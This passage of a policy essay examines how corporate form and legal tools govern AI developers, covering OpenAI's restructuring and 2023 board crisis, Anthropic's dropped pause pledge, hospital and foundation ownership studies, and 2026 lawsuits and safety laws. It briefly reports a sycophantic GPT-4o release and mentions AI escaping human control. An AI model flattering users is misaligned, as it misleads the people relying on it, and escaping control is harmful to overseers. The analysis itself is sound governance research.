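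Musk, who owned another competitor, sued OpenAI and made an unsuccessful bid for the nonprofit that controlled it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025). He offered $97.4 billion in February 2025. Had the board accepted, one of OpenAI's fiercest critics would have controlled the company.

A competitor's objection can still be right, and independent nonprofits and former employees who had no rival product to sell made much the same argument as Meta. Musk's bid also gave the attorneys general a public figure to compare with OpenAI's own valuation. OpenAI was reportedly considering a stake of about $30 billion for the nonprofit, and his offer suggested that control of the company was worth much more. The comparison is rough, because he was offering to buy more than a block of shares and may have bid partly to obstruct the restructuring.

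The Paramount review shows how the law can limit rivals' influence. Project Rise Partners, which also wanted to buy Paramount, urged the FCC to investigate a Chinese company's investment in Skydance and the planned use of AI in newsrooms. Skydance accused the group of seeking a delay so that a lawsuit might force Paramount to consider its bid. The Communications Act forbids the FCC to consider whether a different buyer would serve the public better, and the agency rejected the objections. The review still took more than ten months, partly because the companies changed their application, which required a second round of comments.

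Rivals can cause the most trouble when a change cannot go ahead until officials have dealt with every objection. Letting rivals submit evidence by a fixed date, but not delay the decision, would keep most of the benefit of hearing from them. If companies only had to disclose changes, rivals would have little to obstruct, although they would certainly read the disclosures.

### Leaving the state or the country

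A state can enforce rules on corporate form only against companies within its jurisdiction. A Delaware company can usually reincorporate elsewhere with a board resolution and a majority vote of its stock, and OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed leaving California during the negotiations. A state that constrains its companies may therefore lose taxes, jobs and any influence over the developers that leave. Followers of Romano also see an advantage in companies' freedom to leave, because it discourages states from making bad rules.

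Competition among states to attract companies protects directors and shareholders, because they choose the new state when a company moves. A chatbot's users have no say in that choice, so the competition tends to remove rules that protect outsiders at some cost to shareholders, even when those rules are good.

How easily a company can escape a rule depends on the type of law the rule belongs to. A requirement in Delaware's corporate law binds only Delaware companies. Other states have difficulty filling the gap, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about a company's internal affairs. For this reason, Delaware's Supreme Court refused in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005) to apply a California rule on shareholder voting to a Delaware company. Charity law has a wider reach, so California could supervise OpenAI even though it is a Delaware nonprofit.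 OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California made that supervision harder to escape.

Federal rules can reach further. The FCC's power over Paramount came from the company's broadcast licences, so Paramount could not have escaped it by moving to Texas. A developer that moved abroad would leave behind staff, data centres and investors, and would still need access to American customers. Congress used that access as leverage against TikTok's Chinese owner.

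The risk that companies will leave is most serious when a single state uses its corporate law to impose a veto or a required form. Few companies would move to avoid publishing their share structure, and a company that sells shares to the American public must disclose this to the SEC wherever it is incorporated.

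## Does corporate form change how a company behaves?

People who want officials to protect a nonprofit's or a trust's control of an AI company assume that this control makes the company behave better. Some of their opponents assume that corporate form matters so little that rules on conduct can replace it. There are too few AI companies to settle the question with statistics. Hospitals, nursing homes and industrial companies offer better evidence because thousands of them do similar work under different kinds of owner.

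### Companies that choose a form already differ

Simple comparisons between corporate forms can mislead. According to *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals in the United States thought staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofit ones. But the for-profit hospitals were less likely to be large, rural or major teaching hospitals, and any of these differences might affect staffing.

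Organisations choose their form, or have it chosen for them, for reasons that also affect how they behave. Economists call this the selection problem, and comparing the same organisation before and after a change does not solve it. *Does Nonprofit Ownership Matter for Firm Performance?*, a study of American nursing homes from 2006 to 2017, shows that homes in financial distress were more likely to convert from nonprofit to for-profit. After converting, homes raised their margins by cutting costs. A home that was running out of money might have had to make those cuts anyway.

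It is also hard to tell whether corporate form changes how AI companies behave. Anthropic's founders set up a public benefit corporation and a trust because they were already worried about dangerous AI. If the company is more careful than its rivals, that concern could explain both the care and the structure.

Researchers deal with selection in two main ways. They can compare organisations that changed form with similar ones that did not, and measure how much the two groups diverged. Or they can look for an outside influence, such as a change in the law, that made some organisations more likely to convert for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

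### Hospitals that became for-profit

Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha took the first approach in 2014. They compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with others of similar size and teaching status in the same markets (The Incidental Economist, *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*), using 631 comparison hospitals (HealthDay, *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins*, 2014). The converting hospitals started with lower profit margins, which then rose by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points at the others. Death rates, the quality of care, and the proportions of poor, disabled and minority patients did not change noticeably.

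Jha concluded that profit status is "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care, as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014). But Jha's team used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, so they could not see what happened to uninsured patients. They acknowledged that charity care might have fallen.

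Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, found cuts in that kind of care. Their working paper follows 5,064 hospitals that began as private nonprofits or government hospitals, 509 of which became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point for each of three legal hurdles: approval by the attorney general, approval by another agency, and a "certificate of need", a permit for major investments and changes of ownership. States changed these hurdles 29 times, and hospitals in states with higher scores were less likely to convert. The researchers then estimated the effects of conversion using only the differences in conversion rates that the laws explained.

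Hospitals that became for-profit spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes and usually pays hospitals less than their costs. They added intensive care beds for surgery, which is profitable, and cut other intensive care beds. Nonprofit hospitals nearby then saw more emergency patients. Patients at the converted hospitals were less satisfied, although that result comes from a weaker method. In areas with only one hospital, conversion raised medical costs but had no measurable effect on mortality.

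The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The estimated fall in emergency spending, $55,000 per bed for a moderate increase in the likelihood of being for-profit, is larger than the average hospital's entire emergency spending of about $40,000 per bed. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that their method picks up hospitals in serious financial trouble, where the effect is unusually strong. The method also assumes that the laws affect hospitals only by preventing conversions. That is open to doubt for one of the three hurdles, certificates of need, because they limit investment directly. The researchers did check that the laws had no effect on hospital mergers in general or on conversions in the opposite direction.

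They also tested weaker rules, including advance notice, public hearings and monitoring after a conversion, and found that none was significantly linked to the number of conversions.

They attribute the cuts to the loss of tax-exempt status. To keep its tax exemption, a nonprofit hospital must do specific things, such as running an emergency room that is open to people who can't pay. The converted hospitals cut the services that the tax rules had required. They did not become clearly more profitable overall, because they also lost tax breaks, donations and grants. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, that "the whole thing looks like a wash". On this account, nonprofit hospitals serve their communities largely because the government pays them to do a list of things it can check, whereas OpenAI's mission contains no such list.

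The evidence on deaths is mixed. Older research, mostly on hospital conversions in the 1990s, generally linked them to higher mortality. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied 258 government hospitals that passed into private hands between 2000 and 2018. It estimated that by the end of the period privatization was causing about 920 additional deaths a year and saving local governments $694 million, or roughly $750,000 per additional death. Private operators employed fewer people and attracted more profitable patients. But these hospitals left government control, which is a bigger change than a private nonprofit's move to for-profit status.

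### The same legal form under different owners

Most American nursing homes are for-profit, so researchers can also study whether it matters who owns a for-profit company. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Patients at these homes were healthier on arrival than those elsewhere, which would normally make the homes look safer than they are. To correct for this, the paper uses how far patients lived from the available nursing homes, which affects where people go but has little to do with how ill they are. After this correction, private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%.

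An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated the increase at 10% and the lives lost at 20,150 over twelve years. The data covered more than 7 million patients, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes*. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the researchers could compare homes owned by private equity with other for-profit homes and separate the effect of private equity from that of joining a chain.

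The nursing homes on both sides of that comparison were for-profit companies, so their legal type cannot explain the difference. It probably came from how much profit the owners wanted and how soon. For an AI company, who controls it and what returns they have promised investors therefore matter at least as much as the words "public benefit" in its charter.

The result does not fully carry over even to hospitals. *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* found no evidence that patients were more likely to die or be readmitted after private equity funds bought a hospital, although patients became less satisfied. Satisfaction fell by similar amounts when other companies bought hospitals, according to a Cato Institute brief on the research. The funds made lasting cuts to administrative jobs and pay, especially at hospitals that had been nonprofit, while the number of core medical workers fell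 only temporarily.

### Companies controlled by foundations

The closest parallel to OpenAI's structure is a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation, as many large Danish companies are. Bosch in Germany and Tata in India have similar owners. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) compared 394 Danish companies of this kind with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundations changed their stakes less than other main owners did. Their companies borrowed less, with equity funding 52% of assets on average, compared with 42% at the others. Fewer of them closed or disappeared in a merger (1.5%, compared with 2.8% of the others).

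Size could explain some of this, since the foundation-owned companies had 817 employees on average and the others had 38. The researchers repeated their tests using only large companies, and then only family-owned ones. Most of the differences remained, but the lower closure rate did not persist in the comparison with family firms. On an index of long-term behaviour from 0 to 1, foundation-owned companies averaged 0.48 and the rest 0.46, so the difference in everyday decisions was small.

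Foundation owners may give up some profit, and their companies may do more for outsiders. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that foundation-owned companies in Germany employed more people for their size than matched companies and performed slightly worse financially. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* compared listed foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2020 with firms matched by size and industry, and linked foundation ownership to higher environmental and social ratings. The foundation-owned companies also kept up their environmental and social work more consistently in economic downturns, according to Copenhagen Business School. These ratings are an imperfect measure of conduct because they depend partly on what companies publish.

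Much of this research comes from Copenhagen, where foundations that own companies have helped fund it. *The Governance of Foundation owned Firms* (2023) acknowledges money from the Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations, among others. This funding is a reason for some caution, though the Danish ownership and accounting data come from filings that every company must make.

A more important limit is that Danish foundations usually aim mainly to preserve the company, and the evidence suggests that they are good at it. The OpenAI Foundation's mission could require the opposite, for instance if it had to stop a product that would be very profitable for OpenAI. The Danish research shows that a nonprofit owner can keep a business for a long time and refuse to sell it, but not whether that owner would restrain the business to protect people outside it.

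### Public benefit corporations

Research on PBCs is much thinner, and no study appears to have compared their conduct with that of ordinary companies as carefully as the hospital studies compared types of owner. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), read the purposes in the charters of the most economically important PBCs and judged most of them too vague and aspirational to have legal significance. Haskell Murray, in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), found that fewer than a tenth of the benefit corporations he checked had complied with their state's reporting rules.

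Selection is especially hard to rule out here, because companies become PBCs voluntarily and give up little by doing so. The clothing company Patagonia became a benefit corporation in 2012 but had been giving a share of its sales to environmental groups since the 1980s, so the new status can't explain why it started giving. A better test would follow companies that switched after years of ordinary operation, such as Veeva, but few large companies have done so.

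The weak legal duty, the vague purposes and the poor reporting all suggest that PBC status alone changes little, except perhaps in a takeover.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the board's chair. Four of the board's six members voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who were from outside the company.

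The directors' legal position was about as strong as a board's can be. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit still managed the business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and no vote. The directors needed nobody's approval for the decision, and no shareholder could overturn it.

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave employees no example. His dismissal also cast doubt on an upcoming deal that would have let many of them sell shares and valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

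By 22 November Altman had agreed to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Toner had reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duty. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research under an ordinary corporation, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

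There is only weak evidence that the episode was a failed attempt to put safety first, as it is sometimes described. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to that summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter.

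Dismissing a popular chief executive is also a drastic step for a board, so the staff revolt does not prove that employees would have resisted a narrower decision. OpenAI accepted the two delays that its Safety and Security Committee later requested, though perhaps only because they did it little harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. The company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

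Anthropic dropped the promise without changing its corporate form. Neither its status as a public benefit corporation nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust prevented this, because the promise was in a company policy rather than the charter. Under the earlier policy, the board could approve amendments after consulting the Trust and did not need its consent. If the promise had been in the charter, dropping it would have required a stockholder vote and a filing with the state.

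Critics can reasonably say that the structure failed to hold the company to its best-known safety commitment. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Directors who sincerely believed that could drop the pledge and still think they were serving the public benefit. The PBC duty leaves that judgement to them, so dropping the pledge does not show that they ignored the duty.

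This is an incomplete test of the Trust because the directors it chose did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, seven weeks after the new policy took effect. Still, the trustees do not appear to have objected publicly, and the new majority does not appear to have restored the pledge. They may have agreed with the change or doubted that they could win a dispute with the founders. Outsiders cannot tell which, since neither the board nor the trustees seem to have published their reasons.

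The case is better evidence about the effect of competition than about the effect of corporate form. Anthropic had the most elaborate safeguards of any large developer, and it still decided that it could not stop alone. When a company's decision depends on what its rivals do, changing its board may make little difference.

### Safety ratings set against form

Two nonprofits rated the leading AI developers in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index on the American grade-point scale, where 4 is the best. SaferAI, a French group, gave each company a percentage score for how well it manages risk. The table shows each company's results and its corporate form at the time.

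| Developer | Form in 2025 | AI Safety Index, July | AI Safety Index, December | SaferAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | 35% |
| OpenAI | For-profit business under a nonprofit | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of a listed ordinary corporation | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | 20% |
| xAI | Private ordinary corporation | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | 18% |
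| Meta | Listed ordinary corporation | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | 22% |

The two companies with a mission built into their control structure ranked first and second in every column. That fits the view that corporate form matters, but five companies are too few to establish it. If form had no effect and the ranking were random, those two would still take the top two places one time in ten. The three columns are also not independent tests, since they rate the same companies on much of the same evidence.

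Selection is a problem here too. People worried about AI risk founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, so the founders' concerns could have shaped how the companies behave regardless of corporate form. The AI Safety Index also grades companies partly on their structure and mandate, so a company with an unusual form gets some credit for the form itself.

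Changes over time are slightly more informative. Between July and December, Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 without any change in its corporate form. OpenAI's rose by 0.21 over a period that included the recapitalization, and Anthropic's hardly moved. A company can evidently improve its safety practices without changing its structure. None of the five did well, and in July no company received better than a D on the index for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

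### What an independent board needs besides votes

OpenAI's board had more legal control over the company in 2023 than the OpenAI Foundation has now, but the board lost a dispute with the chief executive within five days. It lacked reliable information, staff who would carry out its decision, and funding that did not come from people who opposed it.

Boards responsible for a mission often know less than the managers they supervise. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) found that nonprofit hospitals have larger boards than for-profit hospitals, with more employees and less industry expertise, and that their chief executives' pay and jobs depend less on results. If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's directors in 2023 could not rely on being told about a major launch. A board in that position will tend to act late or, like the 2023 board, be unable to explain its actions.

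A board depends on employees to carry out its decisions, and AI employees can easily find work elsewhere. They are probably more willing to accept a delay to one model, for reasons they can check, than the unexplained loss of a leader they trust. But they have more money at stake than they did in 2023. By March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at about ten times the valuation used in the share sale that Sam Altman's dismissal threatened.

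The hospital rules had force because a nonprofit hospital that stopped serving poor patients risked losing its tax exemption. At OpenAI in 2023, financial pressure worked against the board, because Microsoft paid for much of the company's computing and could offer jobs to the whole staff. The OpenAI Foundation is now far richer than the old nonprofit, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, which leaves them freer to refuse, though the company still relies on Amazon and Google for computing capacity.

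## Which other legal tools reach an AI company's governance?

Officials outside a company can sometimes force it to disclose information that its own overseers lack, and a few can also block a transaction or a product. Legislators wrote almost none of the laws these officials use with corporate structure in mind, and most apply only when a restructuring involves a merger, a foreign buyer, a sale of shares or a misleading promise.

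### Merger control and Microsoft's ties with OpenAI

Merger law applies when one business gains enough influence over another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice can ask a judge to block a deal that may substantially lessen competition. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can prohibit mergers themselves, though the companies can appeal. The FTC, the European Commission and the CMA have all examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and none of them blocked or changed it.

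The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, soon after Microsoft had helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI. British law recognises three levels of power over a company: material influence over its policy, control in practice, and a controlling majority of the votes. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not moved up to control, partly because OpenAI had become freer to buy computing capacity elsewhere. The CMA therefore had no power to investigate further, but it warned that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

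The European Commission decided in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. It then turned to the partnership's exclusivity clauses, which it could examine under ordinary competition law.

The FTC's inquiry, which began in 2024, also covered Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, which lets it publish what it learns but not alter a deal. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had obtained equity, shares of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exercise some control.

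The British finding shows that an investor can have legally significant influence without a vote or a board seat, since Microsoft had neither. A rule that counted only votes would miss that influence. But merger control misses changes that don't involve another business, such as Anthropic's founders acquiring 50.1% of the general vote or xAI dropping its benefit status. If SpaceX merged with Tesla, the companies would probably have to notify the American agencies, because Elon Musk holds far less than half of Tesla's votes. The agencies would review the merger's effect on competition, not who decides what Grok tells its users.

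American antitrust law has one direct rule about boards, which forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. From late 2023, Microsoft held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which arguably fell outside the rule. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, and said OpenAI's new board had made enough progress that the seat was no longer necessary.

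### Foreign investors and government shares

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller investments in sensitive technology companies if the investor would get a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. The committee can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or reverse one that has already closed.

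The committee works in private, so outsiders know of its work on AI companies mainly from press reports and prospectuses. In 2023 it reportedly made a fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up in which Altman had also invested. The following year, while the committee was reviewing an investment in the chip maker Cerebras by G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, Cerebras changed the terms so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. Foreign-investment review can thus change a company's share structure, but only to limit foreign influence. No order concerning OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI appears to be public.

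Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 goes further, because it also covers British buyers. Anyone whose stake would cross 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes in a company doing certain kinds of AI work in Britain needs the government's consent first, and a deal without consent is void. This is probably the closest existing law to one requiring prior approval for changes of control at AI developers. However, it covers few of them, because it counts only AI work on identifying or tracking people, objects or events, on advanced robotics, or on cybersecurity. The government may also refuse a deal only on national security grounds.

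A government can hold a special share, often called a golden share, that gives it a permanent veto over certain company decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel after obtaining a share that lets the president veto steps such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. China used a similar tool in 2021, when a state-backed fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

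No American AI developer appears to have issued such a share. Issuing one would require no new statute if the company agreed, and the share could stop a founder from removing a safeguard years later. But a political officeholder would control it and could demand favours in return for consent, as the FCC did in the Paramount review.

Federal officials can already act on a model much faster than on a company's structure. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for users abroad, citing national security, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

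### Securities disclosure and Altman's investments

In May 2026, ten Republican attorneys general tried to use OpenAI's planned listing to examine its chief executive's conflicts of interest by asking the SEC to review the company's filings strictly. Their reason was that state pension funds would probably end up owning OpenAI's shares (Montana Attorney General, *Attorney General Knudsen asks SEC to strictly scrutinize OpenAI’s filings*).

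Altman holds no OpenAI shares directly, although he has an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. He also owns stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI or have negotiated with it, including Cerebras and the nuclear fusion company Helion, according to AFP's *OpenAI*. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that the attorneys general argued this gives him only a limited interest in OpenAI's own performance. A contract with OpenAI could raise the value of his other shares even if it were a bad deal for OpenAI.

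Securities rules address insider deals by requiring disclosure. A company selling shares to the public must describe any recent transaction above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest, and explain its policy for approving such deals. These disclosures go in its registration statement, which it must publish at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so the public would learn about the deals before the shares went on sale.

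The attorneys general went further, urging the SEC in their letter not to let plainly improper conduct continue once OpenAI went public. The SEC declined to comment to AFP on the request. It can punish a false or missing disclosure, but it cannot forbid a lawful conflict of interest that the company has described accurately. Stock exchange rules would add a modest constraint after a listing, because they require independent directors to review transactions of this kind.

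The House Oversight Committee had opened its own inquiry days earlier. It asked OpenAI for a briefing and its governance policies, and said it wanted to prevent charitable donations from raising the value of companies that executives had stakes in. A congressional committee can publish what it finds but cannot order a company to change its board.

### Consumer protection

Consumer-protection law bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce their states' laws. They can demand documents and sue even if a company hasn't changed its structure.

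A settlement under these laws can nevertheless change a company's governance. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to end an FTC case over users' privacy and to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg could not remove the committee's members on his own, but he kept his majority of the shareholder votes. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and one objected that the settlement barely changed the company's structure or financial incentives. Still, it is the best American precedent for officials imposing a safeguard on a founder-controlled technology company that had never been a charity.

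The investigation of OpenAI that began on 12 June 2026 covers choices that shape how ChatGPT treats its users. The New York attorney general's office sent a subpoena covering advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, minors and older people, company policies and model sycophancy. Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, cites The Wall Street Journal for the figure of 42 states. The Associated Press reported only that several states were involved, and none of the dozen offices it contacted had replied.

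Investigators who subpoena OpenAI's documents could learn who approved the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, what testers had warned about and whether any director knew. Neither the OpenAI conditions nor securities law guarantees that outsiders will learn this. But answers to a subpoena normally stay confidential unless a case goes to court.

The FTC followed in October with demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and plans to question top executives, according to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. This may be the first federal investigation of the two companies' safety practices under consumer law. The FTC has not accused either company of a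 violation.

On 14 October, eight states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arkansas also wants limits on advanced testing and on developing models that can improve themselves until OpenAI has more safeguards, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, OpenAI would have to show that such models are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to apply that test because researchers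 do not agree on how to measure alignment.

### Florida's request for a court order

Florida has asked for the most intrusive remedy so far. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, after an investigation into a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the case ends.

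The motion would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, describing the chatbot as safe, or letting it claim to have human feelings. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show a substantial likelihood of winning. A private plaintiff would normally also have to prove that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair.

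If a judge granted the first request, OpenAI would need a third party's approval for each new model, whatever its directors wanted. This would require prior approval of the company's conduct but leave its structure unchanged. The motion does not name the third party or specify how it would decide, according to the list of requests in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

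Enforcing the order would also be difficult. The statute makes such injunctions effective throughout Florida, and Tom's Hardware doubted in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* that an injunction could stop development elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that any policy should cover the whole industry. It had earlier tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state court does not appear to have ruled on the injunction.

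The motion quotes Paul Christiano, one of the two outsiders on the OpenAI Foundation's board, who said publicly in September that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control. An official in another state could therefore use his warning as evidence in court.

### Frontier safety laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act does not prescribe a board or a share structure, but several of its duties concern how a company governs itself:

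- The company must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for carrying the framework out.
- It must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
- If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- It must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter.

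The last duty could help with a weakness in the OpenAI conditions, which is that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), depends on what reaches the PBC's directors. An engineer's report through the anonymous channel must reach those directors, so it should reach him too. The duty would not have helped with the warnings before the Hugging Face attack if nobody had used the channel.

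California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A safeguard in the framework is therefore enforceable for as long as the company keeps it there. But the company can remove it without anyone's consent and explain why afterwards, so the law constrains departures from the current text and only monitors changes to it.

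New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. As amended in 2026, it also appears to require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and to update it when ownership changes. If so, it would be the first American AI safety law to deal directly with control of a company, though only through disclosure. Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, which appears to add a requirement for independent audits.

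The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds detail about governance. Signatories promise to make the board responsible for overseeing risk, executives for managing it, and internal or outside auditors for checking the work. They also promise to give those people enough money, staff and access to information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

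Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, but it cannot use these powers to block a new class of shares.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors.

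The committee would receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On paper, its members would get better information than Kolter does under the OpenAI conditions, but the accord does not explicitly give the committee power to stop a release.

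Under the accord, Meta and xAI also promise to adopt a required element of OpenAI's structure. The accord does not explain what makes a director independent when one person controls the election of the board, as Zuckerberg does at Meta and Musk does at SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. The companies are to develop standards together.

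No official can sue under the accord itself, but the FTC or a state could argue that a company deceived the public if it advertised an audit that never took place. Consumer-protection law might therefore give the promises some force, provided the company made them in marketing or other statements that customers relied on. The accord suggests that legislators may eventually want to write its four steps into law.

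### Musk's case against OpenAI

Private plaintiffs can also challenge a change of structure if they have standing, the legal right to bring a case. A stockholder with a large enough holding can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had no such stockholders before its restructuring, and Musk sued as a donor.

A donor usually cannot sue over how a charity uses a gift. Musk claimed that his gifts, worth tens of millions of dollars, had created a charitable trust that OpenAI's leaders broke by pursuing profit. He also accused the defendants of unjust enrichment and Microsoft of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to halt the conversion while the case continued, but let the trust claim go to trial. OpenAI answered that Musk had known about and supported the plan for a for-profit company, and had wanted to control it himself.

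The spring 2026 trial in Oakland revealed evidence that no regulator had published, including the SSC's requests to delay models and the insiders' stakes in Cerebras. Hindustan Times reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his investments, and that Altman had kept out of recent talks about a deal with Helion. Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, but the other directors still know that their chief executive would gain from it.

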